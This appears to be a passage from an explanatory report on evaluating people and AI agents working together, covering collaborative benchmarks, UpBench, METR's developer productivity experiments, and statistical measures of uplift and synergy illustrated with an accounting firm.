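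Recordings of this kind show how people really divide the work, but they are hard to use for comparing agents. Another agent would have drawn a different layout, and the architect would have responded differently. The adoption rate is also an imperfect measure of quality, since a careless person adopts more outputs, so the firm could have a second accountant check a sample of the adopted ones for errors.

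AI models have so far been poor at judging the recordings, though using them would be much cheaper. GPT-6's predictions of whether people would adopt, modify or reject an output scored 51.3% on F1, a measure that penalises both missed cases and false alarms. Its estimates of people's satisfaction had a correlation of only 0.38 with their actual ratings. Models tended to overestimate satisfaction, which would make them bad at finding the sessions that went wrong.

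### Scripted teammates

Wu, Pappu and colleagues take a more controlled approach in *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026). Their Collaborative Intelligence Benchmark tests an agent on 240 tasks in teams of two to five members. One teammate creates a problem, for example by pressing for an unsafe shortcut or by withdrawing from the discussion while holding a key fact. This teammate speaks only in prewritten lines, and AI judges choose the next line by classifying the agent's last message. The other teammates are AI models, so no people take part.

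Each model first does the task alone with all the facts, and only the tasks it solves this way count towards its score. It also does the task in a team where nobody causes trouble. If it succeeds in both cases but fails with a difficult teammate, the failure is probably due to its teamwork. The benchmark's main advantage over a simple team result is that it separates teamwork from technical skill.

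All 19 models did worse with the difficult teammate, by between 20 and 47 percentage points. The leading models passed at least 93% of the tests of resisting unsafe pressure and reporting misconduct, but only 45% of those that required noticing an upset colleague and bringing that person back into the work. Models with nearly the same general capability differed by up to 11 points in overall score.

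Some of these scores depend on what the designers consider good teamwork. In negotiations, the leading models fully passed only 14% of tests because they usually accepted a teammate's weaker offer. Yet the agreements kept most of the total value available to the two sides, and some employers might prefer an agent that concedes small points. The teammates' lines are also scripted, so the test covers only problems the designers anticipated. It would not show, for example, how an agent handles an accountant who misreads its question and confidently answers a different one.

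### Expert feedback on real jobs

*UpBench* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a study by the freelance marketplace Upwork, measured how much an expert's comments improve an agent's work. It used 322 jobs that freelancers had already completed for paying clients. An expert wrote a rubric of 5 to 20 criteria for each job, and a job counted as complete only if the work met every criterion marked critical or important. If the agent failed, an expert commented on each criterion and the agent tried again.

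| Agent's model | Complete at first attempt | Complete after feedback | Share of retried jobs rescued |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 39.8% | 51.2% | 23.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19.9% | 32.3% | 18.0% |
| GPT-5 | 19.6% | 33.5% | 19.0% |

Upwork advertises a rise in completion of "up to 70%", which is GPT-5's relative gain. GPT-5's completion rate rose by 14 percentage points, and the relative gain is large mainly because the rate started so low. Some results are also based on very few jobs. Claude's completion rate in data science rose from 64% to 93%, but there were only 14 such jobs, so feedback led to just four more completed jobs.

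The paper's results don't include the expert's time. VentureBeat reports an average of 20 minutes per review cycle. At the rescue rates in the table, that comes to 86 to 111 minutes of expert time per job rescued. People Managing People's *What Your Agents Can’t Finish Without You* gives 14.5 minutes for runs with feedback and 3.6 minutes for runs without, but these seem to be running times for the whole process, so they can't be used as the expert's time.

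Yi and colleagues give a formula for deciding when the extra help is worth paying for. If a method with human help costs c₂ and succeeds with probability s₂, and the agent alone costs c₁ and succeeds with probability s₁, help pays when a successful job is worth more than

V = (c₂ − c₁) / (s₂ − s₁)

If an expert charges $60 an hour and spends 20 minutes on a failed job, the feedback costs $20. At Claude's rescue rate of 23.3%, that is worthwhile if the finished job is worth more than $20/0.233, or about $86. Most of the jobs had budgets between $10 and $200, so feedback would pay for itself on some and lose money on others.

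The study can't show that the comments caused the improvement, because nobody gave the agents a second attempt without them. Some of the jobs that succeeded after comments might have succeeded anyway. A tester can check this by dividing the failed jobs at random, giving comments on half and simply asking the agent to try again on the rest. Ideally, someone who hasn't seen the comments would grade both halves.

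Other limits make it hard to apply the figures elsewhere. The agents had no web access, so no advice could have helped them complete one of Upwork's sample jobs, which asks for a list of banks copied from a website. The jobs were also deliberately simple, and Upwork says jobs of this kind make up less than 6% of the value of work on its platform. Because the rubrics leave out tone and style, Upwork warns that a "complete" job may fall short of what a professional delivered.

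### Measures beyond the result

Two accountants using different agents may produce equally good reports, one after 30 minutes of work and the other after three hours. The tester should therefore record the minutes each accountant spends on instructions, checking, corrections and manual work. A separate column should show how long the agent runs while the accountant does something else, since this time affects the deadline more than the cost.

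The number of interventions is harder to interpret, because people step in for different reasons. An accountant may answer the agent's question, correct a figure, change her mind about the goal or take over the job. A change of mind isn't the agent's fault, and one takeover usually takes more of her time than several small corrections. A low count can also mean that nobody was paying attention.

For this reason, the firm should plant mistakes, as in its test of the partners, and measure what share the accountants catch. It should also count how often they "correct" something that was right, because an accountant who distrusts everything will catch most mistakes but waste much of the time the agent saves.

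Requests for help also vary in quality. Suppose a client's folder lacks three facts needed for the report, and the agent asks the accountant ten questions. Two of the questions each obtain a missing fact, so the agent has found two-thirds of what it needed, but the other eight wasted the accountant's time. In a useful request, the agent also says what it has already tried and what it will do with the answer, so that the accountant can reply without reading the whole file.

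Kulveit and colleagues suggest choosing measures according to the kind of collaboration. When an agent drafts and a person edits, they would emphasise the improvement in quality and how easy the draft is to revise. When a person supervises an agent that makes the decisions, they would look at how many errors the person detects and whether the person stays attentive over time. They also propose testing people without the AI before and after a session, because someone who relies on an agent may produce better work while learning less.

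### Expected human time

Several of these measures can be combined into one estimate. Let E be the time an expert needs to do the job alone, c the time to check the agent's first attempt, and f the time to give feedback and check the second. The agent passes at once with probability p, and feedback rescues a share r of the failures. If the second attempt also fails, the expert does the whole job. The expected human time is

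T = c + (1 − p) × [f + (1 − r) × E]

Suppose a job takes an expert 240 minutes, the first check takes 20, and feedback with a second check takes 50. If 40% of jobs pass at once and feedback rescues half the rest, the expected time is

20 + 0.6 × (50 + 0.5 × 240) = 122 minutes

This saves almost half of the expert's time. If only 10% pass at once and feedback rescues a fifth of the rest, the result is

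20 + 0.9 × (50 + 0.8 × 240) = 238 minutes

The agent still completes 28% of the jobs but saves only two minutes per job. Spending three minutes writing the instructions would wipe out the gain.

Feedback takes f minutes and saves r × E minutes on average, so it's worth giving only if r is greater than f/E, which here is 50/240, or about 21%. In the second case, the expert would save a little time by skipping the feedback and taking over after the first failure, which would take 236 minutes.

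The average also doesn't show how many jobs are badly delayed. In the first case, 30% of jobs fail twice and take 310 minutes, longer than the expert would have taken without the agent. The proportion is 72% in the second case. A firm with tight deadlines may care more about those jobs than about the average.

The formula assumes that the expert recognises every bad result. If 5% of the accepted jobs contain a hidden error that takes 600 minutes to fix, the first estimate rises by 21 minutes to 143, and the second rises by about 8 minutes. The second increase makes using the agent slower than working alone, provided the expert would not have made such errors. However, an expert who can reuse part of a failed attempt will need less than 240 minutes to finish the job.

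The firm can estimate p and r in a pilot, but the pilot needs a fair number of jobs. If 20 of 50 jobs pass immediately, the estimate of 40% has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points either way. In the first case, that alone changes the expected time by about 23 minutes in each direction.

### The case for testing people and AI together

Kulveit and colleagues argue that this kind of testing should become a central part of AI evaluation, partly because benchmarks influence research and what developers build. Benchmarks that compare an AI model with a person on the same task reward models that can replace people, and give little credit for asking a good question, admitting uncertainty or helping someone learn. Kulveit and colleagues fear that this will push workers out of jobs and lower wages. They argue that tests of teams would encourage AI that makes people more productive.

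A simpler argument, about measurement, is that a model's own score doesn't show how well people will do with it. The Oxford trial strongly supports this. Kulveit and colleagues also cite research by Bansal and others in which making an AI system as accurate as possible could make the team of people and AI perform worse, because people found it harder to predict when the system would be wrong.

The measurement argument is more convincing than the one about jobs, because a developer could raise a team's score by having the agent do nearly everything and leaving the person to click "approve". No one has yet tested whether team benchmarks would lead to AI that supports workers.

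Angela Aristidou, a professor at University College London, proposes judging teams of people and AI over months of live use. This can reveal changes that a one-hour session would miss. The firm's accountants might learn which clients to give the agent, or gradually stop checking its figures because the first hundred were right. Some errors are also discovered only when a bank or the tax office asks about them.

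Cost is the most obvious objection. Tests with people are slower and more expensive than a fixed set of questions, and developers want results for every new version of a model. But the payments to participants can be small. The Oxford trial paid £2.25 a person, or about £2,900 in total, and Kolab paid its professionals $100 each, or about $5,000 before bonuses. Recruiting people, designing the tasks and grading the results can cost much more, and a trial over several months also takes up the time of staff who have other work.

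Kulveit and colleagues propose controlling the cost by testing in three stages. Developers would use ordinary benchmarks to screen models, simulated people to improve how an agent collaborates, and real participants when a system is close to release. They acknowledge that simulated people show less bias, fatigue and emotion than real people, and so can't replace them in the final stage.

Poor repeatability is harder to solve. A different group of accountants may get a different result, and over several months staff leave, the busy season arrives and the firm changes its procedures. Testing each person under several conditions removes some of the variation between people, and larger groups reduce the rest. Kulveit and colleagues think participants' skill at working with AI is an especially important difference and would measure it first. A live trial also needs comparable work done without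 the agent over the same months, or the firm may credit the agent with savings that come from a quiet season.

Results also go out of date quickly. The Oxford researchers finished collecting data in October 2024 and published in February 2026, by which time developers had released much stronger models. In a six-month live trial, the supplier may replace the model halfway through. Testers can reuse part of a trial if they save what people wrote. For example, they could send the opening messages from the Oxford trial to a new chatbot and see whether it asks about the missing symptoms. Testing the rest of the conversation would require new participants, because people's later messages were replies to the old chatbot.

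Finally, some decisions depend on what an agent does unaided. Kulveit and colleagues agree, and give the example of driverless cars, which need thorough testing on their own even though they share the road with people. A safety team has to know what an agent would do if its supervisor were absent or inattentive. The accounting firm also needs to know how its agent performs unaided, even if it never plans to let the agent work alone. If a new version makes twice as many mistakes and the accountants catch them all, the finished reports will look as good as before. The firm will see the change only in the agent's first drafts or in the extra hours its staff spend correcting them.

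## Measuring whether people and AI together beat either alone

Once the accounting firm knows how its agent performs unaided, it can compare three ways of producing the same report: the accountant alone, the agent alone, and the two together. Uplift is the result of the two together minus the result of the person alone. Synergy is the result of the two together minus the better of the two results alone. If T is the success rate together, H the person's and A the agent's,

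uplift = T − H

synergy = T − max(H, A)

Suppose the accountants get 60% of bank reports right alone, the agent gets 85% right alone, and together they get 75% right. The uplift is 15 percentage points and the synergy is −10 percentage points. The agent helps the accountants, but the firm would have more correct reports if the accountants didn't change the agent's drafts.

This happens when people can't reliably tell a good draft from a bad one. Of the agent's 100 draft reports, 85 are right and 15 are wrong. If the accountants fix 5 of the wrong ones but spoil 15 of the right ones, only 75 end up right. When the agent alone does better than people alone, there is synergy only if people fix more reports than they spoil.

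Synergy, the team's gain over the better of the person and the agent working alone, can never be greater than uplift, its gain over the person alone. If the person is better than the agent, the two are equal, so a study that measures uplift also measures synergy, even if it never tests the agent alone. If the agent is better, a study without that test can find a large uplift even when the team does worse than the agent would alone.

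A firm needs to know the uplift if its accountants must write and sign every report anyway, and the synergy if it is deciding whether to keep accountants in the process. Synergy is best measured in money, since the five mistakes the accountants fix may cost more than the fifteen they introduce.

### What live use leaves out

After the firm adopts the agent, its records contain only T, the accountant's success rate with the agent. Nobody sees how she would have done on the same report without it. A 75% success rate is a gain if she would have managed 60% alone and a loss if she would have managed 80%.

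The agent's first drafts are a poor substitute for A because the accountant's instructions shaped them. When the agent works with her, it can also ask her questions that it would otherwise have to answer itself.

Comparing accountants who use the agent with those who don't mixes the agent's effect with differences between the two groups. To measure the uplift, the firm needs similar work done without the agent over the same period, and to measure the synergy it also needs similar work done by the agent alone.

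### METR's first experiment

A randomised experiment supplies the missing comparison by assigning tasks at random to be done with or without AI. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports METR's first experiment of this kind. METR recruited 16 developers from large open-source projects and paid them $150 an hour. On average, the developers had worked on their project for five years, and the project had 1.1 million lines of code.

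Each developer listed real tasks from the project and forecast how long each one would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether the developer could use AI on each task. When AI was allowed, developers could choose any tool or none, and most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They usually recorded their screens, and they reported how long each task took, including time spent on changes after another developer's review. They completed 136 tasks with permission to use AI and 110 without.

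Defining the tasks before the coin flip matters because AI can change what people produce. Earlier field studies counted lines of code or pull requests, but both can rise without more work getting done. In this experiment, the developers wrote 47% more lines per hour of forecast work when they could use AI.

Yet the tasks on which developers were allowed to use AI took 19% longer (confidence interval 2% to 39%). The raw averages differed by 34%, but those tasks happened to be slightly harder, judging by the developers' own forecasts. Becker and colleagues corrected for this, and although the correction is large, they also found a slowdown of similar size with other methods.

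The developers instead expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still thought it had cut it by 20%. Experts in economics and machine learning predicted cuts of 39% and 38%. The developers were fairly good at judging which tasks would take long, with correlations of about 0.6 between forecast and actual times, but they misjudged the effect of AI, which is what productivity surveys are meant to measure.

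In the screen recordings, developers using AI spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share prompting, waiting, reviewing and doing nothing visible. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. Some said working with AI took less effort, which may be why the time seemed shorter.

The 19% slowdown is the effect of being allowed to use AI. In the recordings that Becker and colleagues labelled, developers didn't use AI on 16.4% of the tasks where they were allowed to. If being allowed to use AI had no effect on those tasks, the slowdown on tasks where they did use it was about 19/0.836, or 23%.

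The experiment didn't test an agent working alone. But synergy can't exceed uplift, so a slowdown also rules out synergy in speed for this work.

The result isn't good evidence about other programmers or today's tools. The developers knew their code extremely well, and AI slowed them down more on the tasks they knew best. Becker and colleagues say their results are consistent with large gains on small new projects or unfamiliar code. The finding about beliefs is likely to last longer, since it doesn't depend on how good the tools are.

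### The second experiment

METR (2026) started a second experiment in August 2025, in which 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones worked on more than 800 tasks in 143 projects. When they could use AI, returning developers took 18% less time (interval from 38% less to 9% more), and new developers took 4% less time (15% less to 9% more).

Both intervals include zero. The change from 19% longer to 18% shorter suggests that the tools had improved, but METR thinks the data don't reliably show the size of the gain. The main reason is that more developers now refused to work without AI. Some wouldn't join a study that made them do half their tasks without it. Of those who did join, 30% to 50% said they had withheld some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, so developers had less reason to accept that risk.

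After the coin flip, some developers were also less likely to finish tasks if they couldn't use AI on them, and one finished none of those tasks. If people abandon the longest of those tasks, the average time without AI looks too short and the time saved by AI looks too small.

Developers who ran several agents at once also had trouble reporting their time. Suppose a task takes an hour by hand. With an agent, the developer spends 20 minutes on instructions and checking, and works on something else while the agent runs for 40 minutes. The measured saving is two-thirds if she reports only her own 20 minutes, and zero if she reports the full hour.

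Finally, some developers said the quality of their work differed between the two conditions, for example in how many tests or how much documentation they wrote. Comparing only times leaves out these differences.

### How much the withheld tasks matter

The effect of withholding tasks is easy to calculate. Let w be the share of work that developers withhold, measured by how long it would take without AI. If AI saves a share a of the time on that work and a share b on the rest, the true saving is

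w × a + (1 − w) × b

If developers withhold 30% of their work from an experiment, and AI would save 60% of the time on that work and 5% on the rest, the true saving is 18% + 3.5%, or 21.5%. The experiment includes only the tasks that developers submit, so it would measure a saving of 5%. Adding more tasks that developers are willing to submit would make that estimate more precise but wouldn't bring it closer to 21.5%.

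However, METR's figure of 30% to 50% is the share of developers who withheld tasks, and they withheld only some of their tasks. If all developers are equally busy, and half withhold 30% of their work while the rest withhold nothing, w is 15% and the true saving is about 13%.

The other unknown is a, the saving on the withheld tasks. One developer described avoiding tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without, a saving of 90%. But developers badly misjudged AI's effect in the first experiment, so METR's view that its estimates are probably too low depends on whether developers can tell which tasks benefit most, even if they overestimate the benefit.

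There is some evidence that people and AI together can beat either alone. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the published data and found that AI saved developers 6% of their time overall. The saving was 12% on tasks where developers had expected AI to save at least an hour, and 5% on the others. If 30% of tasks were withheld from the experiment, and AI saved 12% on those too, the true saving would be only about 7%.

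TFD also makes a rougher adjustment, which gives a saving of 20%. It assumes that half the tasks and developers are missing, and gives half the weight to the one developer with the largest estimated gain, 25%. TFD chose these assumptions to favour a high figure and doesn't present the result as a best guess. The adjustment shows that selection could plausibly hide a saving of that size, but we can't tell from the data whether it did.

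### Other ways to measure uplift

METR has proposed several replacements for its design. Each removes one source of bias and adds another:

| Design | Bias it removes | Bias it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone does the same fixed task | Nobody can withhold the tasks where AI helps most | The task may suit AI better or worse than ordinary work does |
| Each person uses AI for all tasks or none | People have less reason to pick tasks according to whether they would mind doing them by hand | People who refuse to work without AI stay away altogether, and differences between people add noise |
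| Short, intensive, well-paid study | Fewer people refuse or leave tasks unfinished | A few days can't show learning, fatigue or the effects on long projects |
| Records of ordinary use | Nobody has to give up AI | People choose when to use AI, and someone has to estimate the results without it |
| Survey | It can cover people and work that experiments miss | People misjudge how much AI helps them |

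A well-known early trial, *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023), measured the effect of the coding assistant GitHub Copilot on a fixed task, in which programmers built a web server in JavaScript as quickly as possible. Becker and colleagues report that it found a 56% speed-up, but they object that building such a basic server is unlike most programming and that AI models have probably seen many similar servers in training. The speed-up may be accurate for that task but a poor estimate for a developer working on a million lines of old code.

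METR has since returned to fixed tasks, now giving every participant AI to avoid refusals. The pilot for *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned participants to use either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. They had eight hours of active working time to speed up a model-training script. The Fable 5 group took about 4.4 hours to match the Opus 4.6 group's eight-hour result, which made them 1.8 times as fast.

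METR's 1.8 is the speedup from using Fable 5 instead of Opus 4.6, so it isn't uplift as defined above. In principle, testers could multiply it by the uplift from an earlier trial. If that trial found that Opus 4.6 made people twice as fast as working alone, Fable 5 would make them about 3.6 times as fast. But this works only if both trials use similar people and tasks, so it would be wrong to multiply METR's 1.8 by a figure from customer service.

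Randomising people costs a great deal of precision. Suppose the firm has 20 accountants who will each write 20 reports, and it wants to know how much time the agent saves. The accountants' own average speeds vary with a standard deviation of 30% of the mean, and the times for one accountant's reports vary by 50%. If ten accountants use the agent for everything and ten never use it, the standard error of the difference is

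√(30² + 50²/20) × √(1/10 + 1/10) = 14 percentage points

If each accountant uses the agent for a random half of her reports, the differences between accountants cancel out. The standard error is 50 × √(1/200 + 1/200), or 5 points, if the agent helps them all about equally. This design would usually detect a real saving of 20%, which the first design would probably miss. The firm should therefore randomise by report while its accountants are still willing to work without the agent.

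### Estimates from records and surveys

Records of ordinary use are easy to collect, but they don't show how long the work would have taken without AI, so that has to be estimated. METR (2026) tried this with 5,305 transcripts of coding sessions by seven of its own staff. An AI judge estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed for each successful piece of work, and METR divided this by the time the staff member had spent. The estimated speedups ranged from about 1.5 to 13 times.

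METR treats these figures as a soft upper limit on uplift. In METR's check of 34 cases, the AI judge usually gave longer times than people did. The transcripts also leave out work done without AI. Someone who is four times as fast for half the day and spends the other half in meetings is only 2.5 times as productive overall.

Some of the work would also not exist without AI. In a sample of eight pull requests from one staff member, the person would have skipped 3.5 without AI, and these made up about 47% of the estimated time. Counting all of that time as a saving overstates the benefit, because the person would not have spent it otherwise.

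METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers and asked how much more value they created with AI, as well as how much faster they worked. The two can differ widely. A researcher might use AI to quickly build an interactive dashboard that she would never have spent days building by hand. Her speed-up on that task is large, but the value to her may be small. Asking about value is more useful to an employer, but the answers still depend on people's impressions.

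Counting merged code avoids relying on people's impressions, but it brings back the problem that the output itself changes. In a July 2026 piece listed in METR's *Notes*, Thomas Kwa starts from Anthropic's report that its contributors merge eight times as much code a day as before AI. He argues that, under standard economic assumptions, coding agents alone make individual researchers more than twice as productive. This estimate is far below eightfold because the additional code may be worth less, and it depends on the assumptions about how much less.

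A natural experiment can provide a comparison without asking anyone to give up AI. Hua used the suspension of Fable 5 for a difference-in-differences analysis, which subtracts the change among developers who had never used the model from the change among those who lost access to it. This comparison is valid only if both groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount. The developers who lost access opened 5.0 pull requests a day during the suspension, compared with 4.8 before the model's release and 5.2 after it returned. But they still had other AI models, so the study didn't measure how they would have worked without AI.

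Hua's small differences are compatible with METR's 1.8-times result. METR's participants worked on one task with a measurable result that could keep improving. Hua's developers could respond to a better model by attempting harder work, which a count of pull requests would not measure.

Estimates for a whole company measure individual uplift less directly. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) uses internal data on models, staff and computing power to estimate that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. This is a useful estimate of what the company's people and agents achieve together,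 but it doesn't measure what either would achieve alone.

### When teams beat both

All of these methods concern uplift, or the gain from one model over another. Research on synergy, where a person and an AI system together beat either alone, mostly uses experiments that test people, AI systems and teams on the same tasks. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 such experiments published between 2020 and 2023. On average, teams did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the person or the AI system was better alone. Teams tended to do worse than the AI system alone when it was better than the person, but better than either alone when the person was better. Results were worse for making decisions, such as judging whether an image is fake, than for creating content.

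Those experiments predate current agents, but newer analyses of medical data show the same pattern. Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Beyond "AI Helps Humans"*, reanalysed two studies in which clinicians judged chest X-rays or possible melanomas with and without AI support. In all six settings, which together covered 8,723 judgements, clinicians with support did better than clinicians alone but worse than the model alone.

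The scores depend on how close a stated probability p comes to the truth y, which is 1 if the patient has the condition and 0 if not:

score = 1 − (p − y)²

The uplift was 0.084 and the synergy −0.021 for melanoma with plain AI support, compared with 0.006 and −0.018 for one of the chest X-ray settings. Two of the six uplifts were small enough to be due to chance, while the shortfall against the model was more than twice its standard error in five settings.

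This way of scoring may favour the model. A clinician who is sure a patient is ill but writes 80% scores 0.96, while a model that gives 99% scores 0.9999, although both would choose the same treatment. Some clinicians also saw the same case more than once, which may have affected their later judgements. The Oxford trial of medical chatbots suggests the same for the general public.

Khosravi and Huo contrast this with a coding benchmark on which agents alone solved 0.67% of tasks, people alone 18.89%, and people with agents 31.11%. Because people did better than agents, uplift and synergy are both 12.2 percentage points. The benchmark's makers designed it for collaboration, so the result is much stronger evidence that synergy is possible in programming than that it is common.

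The difference probably depends on what the person and the AI each contribute. A clinician and a model looking at the same X-ray largely do the same job, and the clinician has to decide when to overrule a model that is usually right. In the coding tasks, people evidently supplied something that the agents lacked. This synergy can disappear with the next model. If a new agent solves 40% of the tasks alone and the team still solves 31%, the team's synergy falls from 12 points to −9.

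### Replaying a sample of the work

The most direct test of synergy is to do every job three times, once with the person and agent together, once with the person alone and once with the agent alone. If a bank report takes an accountant two hours, the accountant-only versions of 200 reports would add 400 hours of work. Khosravi and Huo propose repeating only some of the jobs and give a rule, TEAM-DESIGN, for choosing them.

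The firm would first run a small pilot in which it does each job all three ways. It would use the pilot to learn how to predict the missing results from what it records about ordinary jobs, such as how long the agent ran and how many errors the agent reported. It would then give every later job two probabilities, one for a replay by an accountant alone and one for a replay by the agent alone. Two separate random draws would decide which replays happen, so a job may get both, one or neither.

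Each probability follows the rule

q = √[λ × s / (η × d² × c)]

with a maximum of 1 and a minimum that the firm sets above zero. Here s is the expected squared error in predicting the missing result, c is the cost of the replay, and d is roughly the gap between the gain in the pilot and the smallest gain the firm would accept. The weight λ shifts money between the two comparisons, and η makes the total match the budget.

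For accountant-only replays, a report is therefore half as likely to be replayed if it costs four times as much to redo, and twice as likely if the expected squared error in predicting its result is four times as large. Under this rule, the firm spends little on jobs where it can already guess how the accountant would have done.

The gap d matters because a small gain takes far more evidence to confirm than a large one. Suppose the firm has retrained its accountants, and the pilot gives 90% success together, 75% for accountants alone and 85% for the agent alone. Working together then gains 15 points over the accountants and 5 over the agent. If the differences between jobs have a standard deviation of 40 points, the firm needs about 60 fully replayed jobs for a 90% chance of confirming the first gain, and about 550 for the second. Splitting the budget equally would spend too much on the first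 comparison, so the rule shifts money to the second.

To avoid bias from the uneven sampling, the firm starts with the predicted gain for every job and corrects it for the jobs it replays. Suppose the accountant and agent together score 75 out of 100 on each of five similar reports, and the firm predicts 60 for the accountant alone. It replays one of the five, and the accountant alone scores 64. The other four each count as a gain of 15. The replayed report represents all five, so the firm subtracts five times the prediction error of 4 from its predicted gain of 15, leaving −5. The average gain is 11, the same as if the firm had replayed all five and the accountant had scored 64 each time.

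The firm concludes that the team is better than both alternatives only if the lower confidence limits of both gains are above the required minimum. Testing each gain at the 5% level is enough to keep the risk of wrongly favouring the team at 5% or less, because that error requires both gains to pass when at least one should fail. A poor pilot makes the estimates less precise but doesn't raise this risk, as long as there are enough later jobs.

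In simulations where one comparison was much harder than the other, the rule correctly confirmed that the team was better in 77.1% of runs. Neyman allocation, a standard method that accounts for cost and uncertainty but not the size of the gap, did so in 65.1% at the same cost. When the two comparisons were equally hard, the rule did worse than Neyman allocation, with 39.1% against 44.4%. Khosravi and Huo also tested the rule on data adapted from the chest X-ray study, using a fifth of the full replay budget. Its typical error was a third smaller than Neyman's but still about as large as the gain being measured, so there were too few replays to measure the gain reliably, even with the better choice of replays.

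The rule hasn't yet been tested in a working organisation, where the replays can introduce errors. An accountant who wrote a report with the agent will remember what it found, so a colleague should do the human-only replay. That introduces differences between accountants, which the firm can limit by assigning colleagues at random. The firm must also run the agent-only replays with the same version of the model and the files as they stood on the original date. Otherwise, changes to the model or files could affect the comparison.
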